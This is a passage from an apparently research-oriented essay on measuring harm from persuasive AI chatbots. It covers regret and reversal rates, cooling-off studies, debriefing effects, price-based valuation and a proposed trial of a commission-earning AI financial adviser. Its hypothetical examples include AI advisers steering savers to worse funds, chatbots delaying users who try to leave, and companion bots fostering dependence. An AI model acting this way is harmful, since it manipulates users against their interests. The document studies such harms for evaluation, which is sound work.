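The scale may not work equally well for chatbot users. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* notes that researchers had validated it only in patients, and that two teams who rewrote it for patients' relatives did not validate their versions. Researchers who wanted to survey the partners of companion chatbot users would also lack a validated version.

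### The same outcome with more regret

Kornowicz and colleagues used the scale in an experiment on AI advice. British participants imagined being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis and chooses to turn to either an AI tool or a senior analyst. The story had eight versions, which varied whether people at the firm usually turned to the AI or the analyst, whether the employee followed that custom, and whether she learned of it from her manager or from colleagues. In every version, the client complains about the report. Participants then filled in the scale as if they were the employee.

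Participants reported more regret when the employee had gone against the firm's custom. They also reported more, on average, when she had used the AI, though this difference was smaller where using AI was the custom. Whether the custom came from the manager or from colleagues made no significant difference. Participants blamed the AI less than they blamed the analyst, which increased regret, presumably because more of the blame then fell on the employee.

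The client was equally unhappy every time, so these differences in regret can't reflect differences in harm. Participants also never learned whether the other option would have produced a better report. The main weakness is that participants didn't make the choice they were asked to regret, and people may feel differently about their own decisions.

Narechania and colleagues asked people to pick the relevant columns from an unfamiliar dataset for a business report. Four groups could request up to ten suggestions, seven relevant and three irrelevant, and a fifth group had none. The researchers attributed the suggestions to an AI, a human expert, a group of analysts or nobody. Although their quality was the same in all four groups, participants who were told the suggestions came from an AI reported more regret at relying on them and also more benefit from them.

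A study that compares regret after AI advice with regret after human advice could find a gap even if the advice were identical. Researchers can measure how much of the gap comes from believing the advice came from an AI by giving some participants the AI's advice under a human's name. Adding a control group that receives no advice would not reveal this.

### Regret without harm

Bad luck is the most familiar source of misleading regret, and a control group removes only some of it. Suppose 1,000 people talk to an AI about the engineer's bet, which costs £20 and pays £100 one time in four, while a control group of 1,000 people doesn't. The AI explains the odds correctly, and 400 of its users take the bet, compared with 200 people in the control group. In both groups, three-quarters of the bettors lose, and 60% of the losers regret betting. As a result, 180 people in the AI group and 90 in the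 control group regret betting.

Subtracting one from the other leaves 90 apparent victims of the AI, although each bet was worth £5 more than it cost. The subtraction removes the regret of people who would have bet anyway, but not that of the extra people who bet and lost. Researchers can avoid this by asking about regret before the draw, when nobody can yet regret the result. They can also compare the losers in one group with the losers in the other. In this example, 60% of the losers in each group have regrets, so there is no sign that the AI's users felt worse about the decision than other bettors did.

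Debriefing can also produce regret. A man may be content with his donation until a researcher tells him that the chatbot had a script. His regret might mean that he now sees a mistake, or only that he feels foolish. Researchers can measure how much regret the debriefing adds by questioning a random half of each group before it and the other half afterwards. The control group needs a debriefing too, because people may have second thoughts whenever a researcher asks them to look back.

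### Harm without regret

People tend to defend their choices. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reviews several experiments on this, including one in which people thought more highly of a racehorse after predicting that it would win. Participants in a control group also defend their choices, so comparing the groups cancels part of the resulting error in measured regret. But a persuasive chatbot gives people reasons for their choice, which may make it easier to defend than a choice made without advice. A closer comparison would be with people whose AI recommends the same option without arguing for it.

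False beliefs are a bigger problem, because someone who still believes what misled her has no reason to regret acting on it. Some of the Claude users who acted on conspiracy theories showed no regret. In such cases, a comparison with a control group can make harmful advice look helpful. If a chatbot convinces investors that the worse fund is the better one, they may report less regret than unadvised investors who have doubts about the fees. Researchers can fix this by giving both groups the correct figures before asking about regret.

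Some regrets take years to appear. The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued in 1994 that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. Suppose a companion chatbot reassures a man that he needn't apply for a course that worries him. He feels relieved that week and at the one-month follow-up, but at 50 he may regret not applying. Only a very long follow-up of both groups in a study could detect this, and by then many participants would have dropped out.

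### Counting reversals

The reversal rate is the share of people who undo their choice when given the chance. For purchases, it is the number of cancellations divided by the number of sales.

Suppose 200 people buy a subscription after talking to an AI, and 30 of them cancel, a reversal rate of 15%. In an equally large group that didn't talk to the AI, 120 people buy and 6 cancel, a rate of 5%. The excess rate is 10 percentage points, or 20 extra cancellations among the 200 sales. With numbers this small, the 95% interval for the excess runs from about 4 to 16 points.

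The AI also brought in 80 extra buyers. If all 20 excess cancellations came from them, a quarter of the induced purchases came undone, over and above the 5% that buyers cancel anyway. Those ordinary cancellations add another four, so the extra buyers cancelled 24 purchases in total:

(30 − 6) / (200 − 120) = 24 / 80 = 30%

Both figures are correct. The 25% is the part beyond ordinary second thoughts, and the 30% is the share of induced purchases that did not last.

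This reasoning assumes that 120 of the AI's 200 buyers would have bought the subscription anyway, and that these people cancelled at the usual 5% rate. But the AI may have affected them too, by helping them pick the right plan or by overselling the product to everyone. The table shows how the results change if the 30 cancellations are divided differently between these 120 buyers and the other 80.

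| Share of the 120 regular buyers who cancelled | Cancellations by regular buyers | Cancellations by the 80 extra buyers | Share of induced purchases undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 37.5% |
| 5% | 6 | 24 | 30% |
| 15% | 18 | 12 | 15% |
| 25% | 30 | 0 | 0% |

The sales figures alone fit every row. The AI may also have talked some regular buyers out of the purchase. If it lost 20 this way, it must have induced 100 others to buy, not 80. If regular buyers cancel at a rate of 5%, 25 of those 100 would have cancelled. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by asking everyone before the conversation whether they plan to buy, which gives a rough idea of who the regular buyers are.

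Even a reliable excess of cancellations doesn't prove that the AI manipulated anyone. A half-price offer also brings in people who care less about the product and are probably more likely to cancel. A fairer test of manipulation would compare the AI with an honest adviser who persuades just as many people to buy.

### Why so few people cancel

A low reversal rate is much weaker evidence that people approve of a decision than a high rate is that they are dissatisfied with it. The best evidence for this comes from cooling-off periods, which give buyers a few days to cancel certain contracts. American lawmakers introduced them in the 1960s and 1970s, largely to protect people from high-pressure selling at home. They expected the influence of the sales talk to fade once the salesman left, and buyers to cancel if they no longer wanted the goods. Researchers who use reversal to measure a persuasive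 chatbot's effect make the same assumption.

Buyers hardly ever use the right to cancel. Jeff Sovern, a law professor, had research assistants call 1,875 American businesses in 2010, most of them home improvement contractors. Of the 200 that answered, 155 said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. About 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% said that 10% or more of their buyers cancelled.

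Sellers may misremember, and those with something to hide were probably less willing to talk. But surveys of buyers have had similar results. In 1981, researchers working for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, questioned more than 1,400 people. Hundreds of them had recently bought something at home, at a sales party or at work, and none had used the cooling-off period to cancel.

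In Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern offers two explanations for why buyers rarely cancel. Sellers may offer better deals because buyers can back out, or the right to cancel may do no good. In his article, he finds the first implausible because such rare cancellations are unlikely to deter a dishonest seller. A third possibility is that most buyers were happy. In the 1981 survey, 78% said they were very satisfied, so approval probably explains part of the low cancellation rate.

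Of the 28 buyers in the survey who were less than very satisfied, about 87% did nothing about it. Most of those who did nothing said they weren't that dissatisfied, but 27% thought acting wouldn't do any good, 27% didn't want to offend the salesperson and 19% found it too much trouble. The group is very small, but these answers show how someone can regret a purchase and still keep it.

Some buyers don't know they can cancel. Among sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of sellers who also mentioned the right to cancel aloud. Sovern didn't randomly assign sellers to mention it, so the two groups may differ in other ways. One seller said they kept quiet because raising the subject might "induce a cancellation".

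Deadlines also matter. In the 1981 survey, 82% of buyers received their goods only after the three-day deadline had passed, so they had to decide whether to cancel before seeing what they had bought. An investor with two weeks to leave a fund is in a similar position, because she will have paid almost nothing in fees by then.

People also forget to cancel a purchase, or put it off. Sovern cites research in which consumers expected to opt out of a purchase later and then never found the time. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work* that people offered a cooling-off period didn't change their minds even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to go ahead.

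Doing nothing is often sensible when the sum is small. If someone values her time at £12 an hour and cancelling takes ten minutes, she should ignore any loss below £2. Recovering the nine pence at stake in the dominated-fund experiment would not be worth 30 seconds of her time.

People grow attached to what they have. The economist Jack Knetsch gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to let them swap. About 89% of those given a mug kept it, as did 90% of those given chocolate. Since chance decided who got which, roughly half of them should have preferred the other item. Nine out of ten people may therefore keep something even when nobody has persuaded them to want it.

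Subtracting the control group's cancellations doesn't solve these problems. If only one unhappy buyer in eight cancels, a product that disappoints an extra 16% of its buyers will show an excess reversal rate of two percentage points. A better approach is to make undoing a choice as easy as keeping it. Researchers can contact everyone and require them to choose between keeping the product and cancelling, so that nobody keeps it by default. Effort and forgetting then no longer prevent reversals, but attachment to the product still can.

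### Reversal before and after disclosure

Before participants learn about the influence, a reversal reflects ordinary second thoughts. Afterwards, it can also reflect new information about the product or annoyance at the adviser. Suppose researchers tell the 170 people who kept their subscription that the AI had a sales target, and 34 of them (20%) now cancel. The 114 remaining buyers in the control group hear a neutral account of the study, and 6 of them (5%) cancel. Disclosure raised the cancellation rate by about 15 percentage points, but these figures don't show why those people cancelled.

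Researchers could split the message, telling a random half of the buyers only the facts the AI had left out, such as the price of a rival subscription, and the other half only that the AI had a sales target. Cancellations in the first group would suggest that people regret the choice, and cancellations in the second would suggest that they object to how the AI led them to it. The separation isn't perfect, because a sales target is also a reason to doubt what the AI said about the product. In the e-book experiments, where a few readers gave up their book after the debriefing, researchers avoided this problem by choosing the sponsored titles at random.

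The order of the questions can matter too. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* raises the possibility that cooling-off rights backfire, partly because people like to stay consistent with their earlier decisions. Someone who has just confirmed that she wants her subscription may be reluctant to cancel it five minutes later, whatever she has learned in between. Researchers can check for this effect by asking some participants only after the disclosure.

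### What a reversal leaves in place

Cancelling a purchase returns the buyer's money but does not always restore their earlier state of mind. The classic evidence comes from *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975). In two experiments, 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates tried an unfamiliar task that required telling things apart. The researchers then told them they had done well or badly, regardless of their actual performance.

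In a standard debriefing, the researchers explained that they had fixed the results in advance and at random. The participants then had no evidence about their ability, yet they continued to think they were good or bad at the task, as the false results had indicated. In the second experiment, other students watched the task and overheard the debriefing, and their impressions of the participant also persisted. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how a first impression can persist after the evidence for it is discredited, generally corrected the participants' views of themselves.

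The same thing happens with beliefs about the world. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave each participant two case studies suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. Participants tended to keep believing in the relationship even after the researchers revealed that they had invented both cases, seemingly in part because they had thought up an explanation for it. If so, chatbots may be especially good at producing beliefs that survive a correction, because they can supply an explanation for almost anything.

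How long such effects last depends on the debriefing. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed people a video of a theft and then asked questions containing false details, such as a red jacket on a woman who had worn a grey one. A week after an ordinary debriefing, some participants still remembered the false details as real. In a second study, with 439 people, they tried a debriefing that named each false detail, and a week later the effect was gone. This fits the conspiracy experiments, where a point-by-point rebuttal pushed belief below its starting level, although researchers measured that belief immediately after the rebuttal.

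People can still remember an event after they stop believing it happened. Greenspan and Loftus describe an experiment in which interviewers led people to remember a childhood balloon ride that had never happened. After the debriefing, more than half of those with a false memory gave it up. Another 38% accepted that the ride hadn't happened but could still picture it. If a chatbot were used in a similar experiment and a participant later said she no longer believed its story, a researcher would record a complete reversal, even though she might still flinch when she thought of it.

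Debriefing can also change participants for the better, which makes them a poor guide to how people fare when nobody tells them the truth. *Fool me twice* (2020) followed up 630 people six months after a study had exposed them to invented political news. According to Greenspan and Loftus, taking part and being debriefed made people less likely to fall for other fake stories.

Reversal rates miss harms from choices that people can't undo. A man who stays up talking to a chatbot until three in the morning can't get his sleep back, and a woman who sends her sister a cruel message can apologise but can't unsend it once her sister has read it. Because nobody can reverse these choices, their reversal rate is zero, the same as for a purchase that every buyer is happy with.

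## Pricing other harms or reporting them separately

One can accept that payoff losses leave out wasted evenings, false beliefs and weakened judgement, and still defend money as the unit for measuring harm. People often put prices on things that aren't sold directly. They pay more to live on a quiet street and want higher wages for night shifts. Researchers could therefore ask participants how much they would pay to avoid a harm, or accept to put up with it, and add the answers to the payoff loss. This is the strongest reply to the complaint that monetary measures are too narrow, because it treats every omitted harm as one that researchers can price but haven't yet.

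### Two prices and how to get honest answers

Willingness to pay is the most someone would pay to get something good or avoid something bad. Willingness to accept is the least they would accept to give up something good or put up with something bad. Suppose a chatbot delays a woman for 20 minutes whenever she tries to leave. She might pay at most £3 for a version that lets her go, but want at least £8 to put up with the delay.

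What a person would pay to be able to leave when she likes can differ from what she would accept to give that up, because she can't pay more than she has and because people grow attached to what they own, as Knetsch found in his experiments with mugs. The choice between the two prices also depends on whether she has a right to leave. If she does, researchers should ask what she would accept to give it up, because asking what she would pay assumes she has no such right.

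Neither answer is reliable if she has a reason to exaggerate. Economists usually address this with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. A participant states the highest price she would pay for something, and the researchers draw a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than her bid, she buys at the drawn price, and otherwise she buys nothing.

A participant's bid decides whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best to bid what access is worth to her. If access to a chatbot is worth £4 to her and she bids £2, she misses a bargain when the random price is £3. If she bids £6, she may have to pay £5 for something worth £4. The method works in reverse for willingness to accept, with a random offer in place of the random price.

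*PRISM-X* (2026) used a variant of the method to price weekly subscriptions to four AI assistants. Participants whose bid covered the researchers' costs could buy access at cost, and two questions checked that they understood the rules. Other studies that name the method may not involve real stakes. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), participants received $15 to bid for premium access to the AI model they preferred, but according to the paper, the bids should be treated as hypothetical or only weakly incentivised.

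Honest bids can also be mistaken. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid 50 cents for success. Someone who thinks she will succeed half the time should bid about 25 cents. If an advertisement convinces her she will succeed 80% of the time, she will bid 40 cents for something worth 25. False beliefs are even harder to price directly. The woman with the savings plan would pay nothing to correct her mistaken belief about fees, because she thinks it is true.

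### Paying people to use social media less

Social media provides the best test of these prices because researchers have also measured how people fare when they use it less. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median price users put on Facebook was $100.

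By the usual reasoning, half the users gained at least $100 from Facebook, yet those who left reported greater well-being. They spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Their political views became less polarised, but they knew less about the news.

The price and the well-being scores could both be right, since people may value Facebook for things that hardly affect their mood, such as news. But after the month away from Facebook, participants put a lower price on it and used it much less. Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual method may overstate what people gain from Facebook.

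In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to identify how much of their digital use people would rather avoid. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They also gave an independently chosen random group a tool for setting daily time limits, most of which users could not override immediately.

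The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after they ended, people who had received them still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and 12 minutes less in the following three weeks. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming. The optional time limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, and participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to have the limit-setting tool for three weeks. People seldom pay to restrict their own access to something unless they expect to use it more than they want to. Someone defending monetary measures could therefore cite the $4.20 as a price people would pay to avoid wasting time.

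Using a model of habit and self-control, the researchers estimated that participants would have spent 31% less time on the apps, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, estimated the cost of this overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year for 254 million American users.

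Forty-eight minutes a day for three weeks is 16.8 hours, so each hour of overuse costs about 28 cents. This is surprisingly low because an hour that someone would rather have spent elsewhere still has some value to her, and the estimate counts only how much more she would have gained from the alternative. A researcher who valued the same 16.8 hours at a wage of $15 an hour would report a loss of $252, about 55 times as much.

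People who overuse a product may still be better off with it. The brief cites estimates that a single platform's benefits to its American users are worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

These prices depend on how well people predict their own app use. The control group underestimated its future use by about 4%, and someone who doesn't expect to overuse an app won't pay for a limit. The participants had also responded to advertisements on Facebook and Instagram early in the pandemic, so neither the sample nor the year was typical of the United States.

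### Products that users wish nobody had

Someone may pay to keep a product only because everyone else has it. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in 2023 with American college students, using the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. They first asked TikTok or Instagram users how much payment they would want for leaving the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked the same question, assuming that the other participating students at the user's university had also received an offer to leave. Finally, they asked students to choose for everyone, themselves included.

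| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted if other students also had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people choose to use something but would prefer that nobody had it. The average user would pay $24 for everyone to leave TikTok, so using it while others do leaves her $24 worse off than a world without it. She would want $55 to leave while others stay, so going without it would leave her $79 worse off than that same world. She therefore stays, and the usual method would record a benefit of $55.

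A similar trap could arise with AI. If every job applicant uses a chatbot to polish her application, nobody gains an advantage, but anyone who stops using one falls behind. An applicant might want $50 to give up her chatbot and still prefer that nobody had one.

The method itself doesn't seem to cause the negative values. When the researchers asked about map apps, where being left out matters less, users on average wanted a large payment in exchange for everyone giving up the apps.

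The size of the trap is less certain. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part. The researchers said they would carry out the mass deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, which they never did. They concede that this "may come close to the boundary of deception". Students asked about Instagram put the chance of the deactivation going ahead at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were no less negative about the platform.

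The answers also depend on the question. When the researchers asked, with no money involved, whether people would rather live in a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. That question was about a permanent, worldwide change, while the 60% figure for TikTok came from a question about four weeks at one university. Even so, the gap between 60% and 33% is a good reason not to rely on either figure alone.

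### When dependence raises the price

Researchers have begun to price chatbots in the same way. *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports how much money American adults would accept to give up tools such as ChatGPT and Claude for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, and the median from $3.40 to $11.40. For 115 million users, the latest average implies a total benefit of $172 billion a year.

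The average is about 11 times the median, so most of that total comes from a minority who want very large payments. This minority may include both programmers who earn much more with AI's help and people who feel unable to go a month without it, and the price alone doesn't distinguish between them.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that describes the method, explains why researchers treat these payments as benefits. Someone who gives up a product no longer has to buy it, so the payment she wants equals what she gains from the product beyond its price. But she may also want compensation for the distress of stopping. The payment is then

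W = b + s

where *b* is the benefit of another month's use and *s* is the distress of going without.

Suppose a man starts using a companion chatbot in January. He enjoys it, could easily stop, and would want $10 to give it up for a month. By June he enjoys it less, so *b* has fallen to $6, but the thought of stopping upsets him, so *s* has risen from zero to $20. He now wants $26, the sum of the two. A researcher who relied on this price would report that his benefit had more than doubled, although he is getting less from the chatbot and has become dependent on it.

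A defender of the method can reasonably say that $26 is the right figure for deciding whether to shut the service down, since the man would suffer if someone took the chatbot away in June, and $26 would be fair compensation. But a study of harm has to compare his situation with how he would have fared if he had never started. In that comparison *s* is never a benefit, because it gives him nothing while he keeps using the chatbot and is a loss if he stops.

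Researchers could check whether dependence inflates the price users put on a chatbot by paying a random half of them to spend a month without it, then asking everyone what they would want for giving it up for the following month. If it does, the price should fall among those who had the break, as it did with Facebook. A fall wouldn't prove dependence, because people also lose useful habits when they stop. Researchers could also ask what users would pay for a tool that limits their use. Someone who wants $26 to give up the chatbot but would pay $5 to use it less probably doesn't regard all of that $26 as a benefit.

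### Wealth, other people and things without a price

The amount people would pay to avoid a harm depends on their wealth. If a rich man would pay £50 to save an hour and a poor woman £5, wasting his hour counts as ten times as harmful as wasting hers. A company that wanted to reduce total harm, measured this way, would make poor people wait rather than rich people. Giving participants equal sums to bid with, as in the experiment with the 50-cent task, helps only a little, because £5 still matters more to the poor woman. Researchers could use the same hourly rate for everyone, but they would be applying their own judgement about fairness instead of the participants' prices.

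Prices also don't include harm to people whom the researchers don't ask. A man may pay for a chatbot that always takes his side, while his wife would pay more to be rid of it. In the social media experiments, students who didn't use TikTok would have paid an average of $65 for the others to leave, a cost that a survey of users would not measure. Researchers can question spouses and non-users, but they can hardly question everyone affected by an election.

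Others object that some harms have no price. Knox and colleagues list eleven kinds of harm that AI companions might cause, including deception, reduced autonomy, worse human relationships and death. It makes sense to price resources such as time and effort, which people regularly exchange for money, but it is much less clear that any sum could make up for losing a friend or the ability to judge for oneself. Someone who gives £10,000 as the price of her closest friendship may just be trying to give the researcher an answer.

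Someone who moves away from friends for a better-paid job may prefer the job overall and still miss those friends as much as ever. The choice therefore doesn't show that the salary replaced what they lost. This is a problem for the usual defence of pricing such losses, which is that people make these trade-offs anyway, so refusing to name a price only hides the one they act on.

### One total or several results

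If researchers can agree on prices, they can add all the harms into a single index. Suppose assistant A costs a user $2 and assistant B takes 20 minutes of her time. Which is worse depends on the value of her time, which the experiment didn't measure. B is worse only if an hour is worth more than $6 to her. Her lost time is worth 9 cents at 28 cents an hour, the rate implied by the social media model, and $5 at $15 an hour.

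Researchers could instead report the $2 and the 20 minutes separately and add that the break-even point is $6 an hour. Readers would still have to weigh money against time, but they could use their own hourly rate. Sometimes they wouldn't need a rate. For example, an assistant that costs $3 and takes 10 minutes is worse than A however much an hour is worth. The best reasons for having an index are that a regulator can seldom rank fifty assistants without choosing a rate, and that a company with several results can advertise the most flattering one.

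*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes an index that divides the weighted improvement in physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being by the resources spent. Even with a good total, an AI system fails if it pushes any important dimension below an agreed threshold or if any group suffers an unacceptable loss. The result must also hold up under different weights.

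In one hypothetical example, a company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. The company would have to redesign the system because the gains can't make up for the losses.

Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the scheme or calibrated its weights. Its thresholds also mean that a loss just past the limit can block a project with enormous benefits, while a slightly smaller loss does not. Even so, people may agree more easily on a minimum level of autonomy than on a dollar value for autonomy.

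A less strict safeguard is to replace the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. An assistant that scores 90 for finances and 10 for relationships has an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30. One that scores 50 on both has a mean of 50 by either method. Ruan and colleagues describe a benchmark that uses a geometric mean across seven dimensions so that a strength in one can't hide a weakness in another.

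### The statistical cost of many outcomes

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when there is nothing to find. If researchers run eight independent tests on a harmless assistant, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%.

Real outcomes often overlap, which usually lowers the figure. Still, a team that measures eight harms and reports only the worst result will often conclude that a harmless product is harmful.

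The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the eight has to pass at 0.625%. The study then needs about 63% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect. Researchers can limit this increase by naming one or two primary outcomes in advance. With two, each tested at 2.5%, the increase is only about 21%. They still report the other six, but treat a surprising result among them as a reason for another study.

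Publishing the plan in advance also lets readers see when researchers depart from it. Bursztyn and colleagues had planned to include 28 pilot responses in the Instagram and maps data but left them out. They reported this and showed that including the responses didn't change the main results. A plan doesn't help much if the seller picks the outcome least likely to reveal harm, so someone else should choose the primary outcomes.

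An index needs only one test, but it can hide a serious harm. Suppose an assistant worsens just one of eight unrelated outcomes, measured on the same scale, and researchers average the eight. Averaging divides the harm by eight but the random variation only by √8, or about 2.8. Detecting the harm then takes eight times as many people as it would if they tested that outcome alone. If the assistant worsens all eight equally, using the average takes only an eighth as many people as testing a single outcome would. An index is therefore better than separate tests at detecting mild harm of many kinds, but worse at detecting harm of one kind.

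### A protocol for an AI financial adviser

Researchers could build on the dominated-fund experiment to test more fully whether an AI adviser that earns commission from one provider harms savers, compared with having no adviser.

1. They register two primary outcomes. One is the share of people who choose the worse fund during the session, reported together with the average payoff loss. The other is the share who choose the worse of two new funds afterwards, without help.
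2. Before the session, participants say how long they plan to spend and estimate what each fund would charge, with a payment for accuracy.
3. The researchers randomly assign participants to four equal groups. One has no adviser, one has an impartial AI adviser, and two have an AI adviser on commission, which promotes the better fund in one group and the worse fund in the other. Fees compound over thirty simulated years, and participants can leave whenever they like.
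4. Participants estimate the fees again and make the unaided choice.
5. The researchers give everyone the correct fees, then reveal any commission. After each step, participants say whether they regret their choice and have to decide whether to keep their fund or switch.
6. A month later, the researchers ask what participants have done with their real savings and whom they have advised, and invite those people to take part.

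The primary comparison is between people whose adviser promoted the worse fund and people with no adviser. If 64% of unadvised people choose the better fund, detecting a fall to 54% requires about 455 people per group, or 1,820 across four groups. This sample size accounts for testing two primary outcomes.

Because the researchers correct any false ideas on the first day, the later survey can measure only the harm that survives a correction.

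One session is too short to reveal dependence, so a second trial would recruit a new sample and give a random half of it unlimited use of an impartial adviser for three months. Each week, the people with access would say how much they intend to use it. At the end, they would say how much they would need to be paid to give it up for two weeks, and how much they would pay for a tool that limits their use. A random half of them would then take a paid break from the adviser, after which everyone with access would give both amounts again.

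The researchers would publish each result in its own unit, with break-even rates where they help. If the adviser on commission saves people ten minutes but costs them £4, it is worth using only for people who value their time at more than £24 an hour, even before counting any other harm.

| Harm | Measure | Timing | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost money | Payoff loss compared with no adviser | During the session | The researchers set the stakes, which are small |
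| Delayed loss | Simulated compounding of fees, then questions about real savings | During the session and a month later | The simulation assumes that nobody notices the fees and switches |
| Harm to other people | Fund choices of the people whom participants advised | A month later | Many of these people will not take part |
| False beliefs | Fee estimates, with payment for accuracy | Before and straight after the advice | Works only for claims that someone can check |
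| Wasted time | Minutes beyond each person's plan, compared with the control group | During the session | Some of the extra minutes may be welcome |
| Dependence | Use compared with intentions, and prices before and after a break | Over three months or more | A high price can reflect either benefit or dependence |
| Loss of autonomy | Unaided choices, transcripts, and how far choices follow whichever fund the adviser promotes | During and straight after the session | Reasonable trust can produce the same choices as manipulation |
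| Choices that people reject | A required decision to keep the fund or switch | After each disclosure | People may switch out of annoyance or keep the fund out of attachment |
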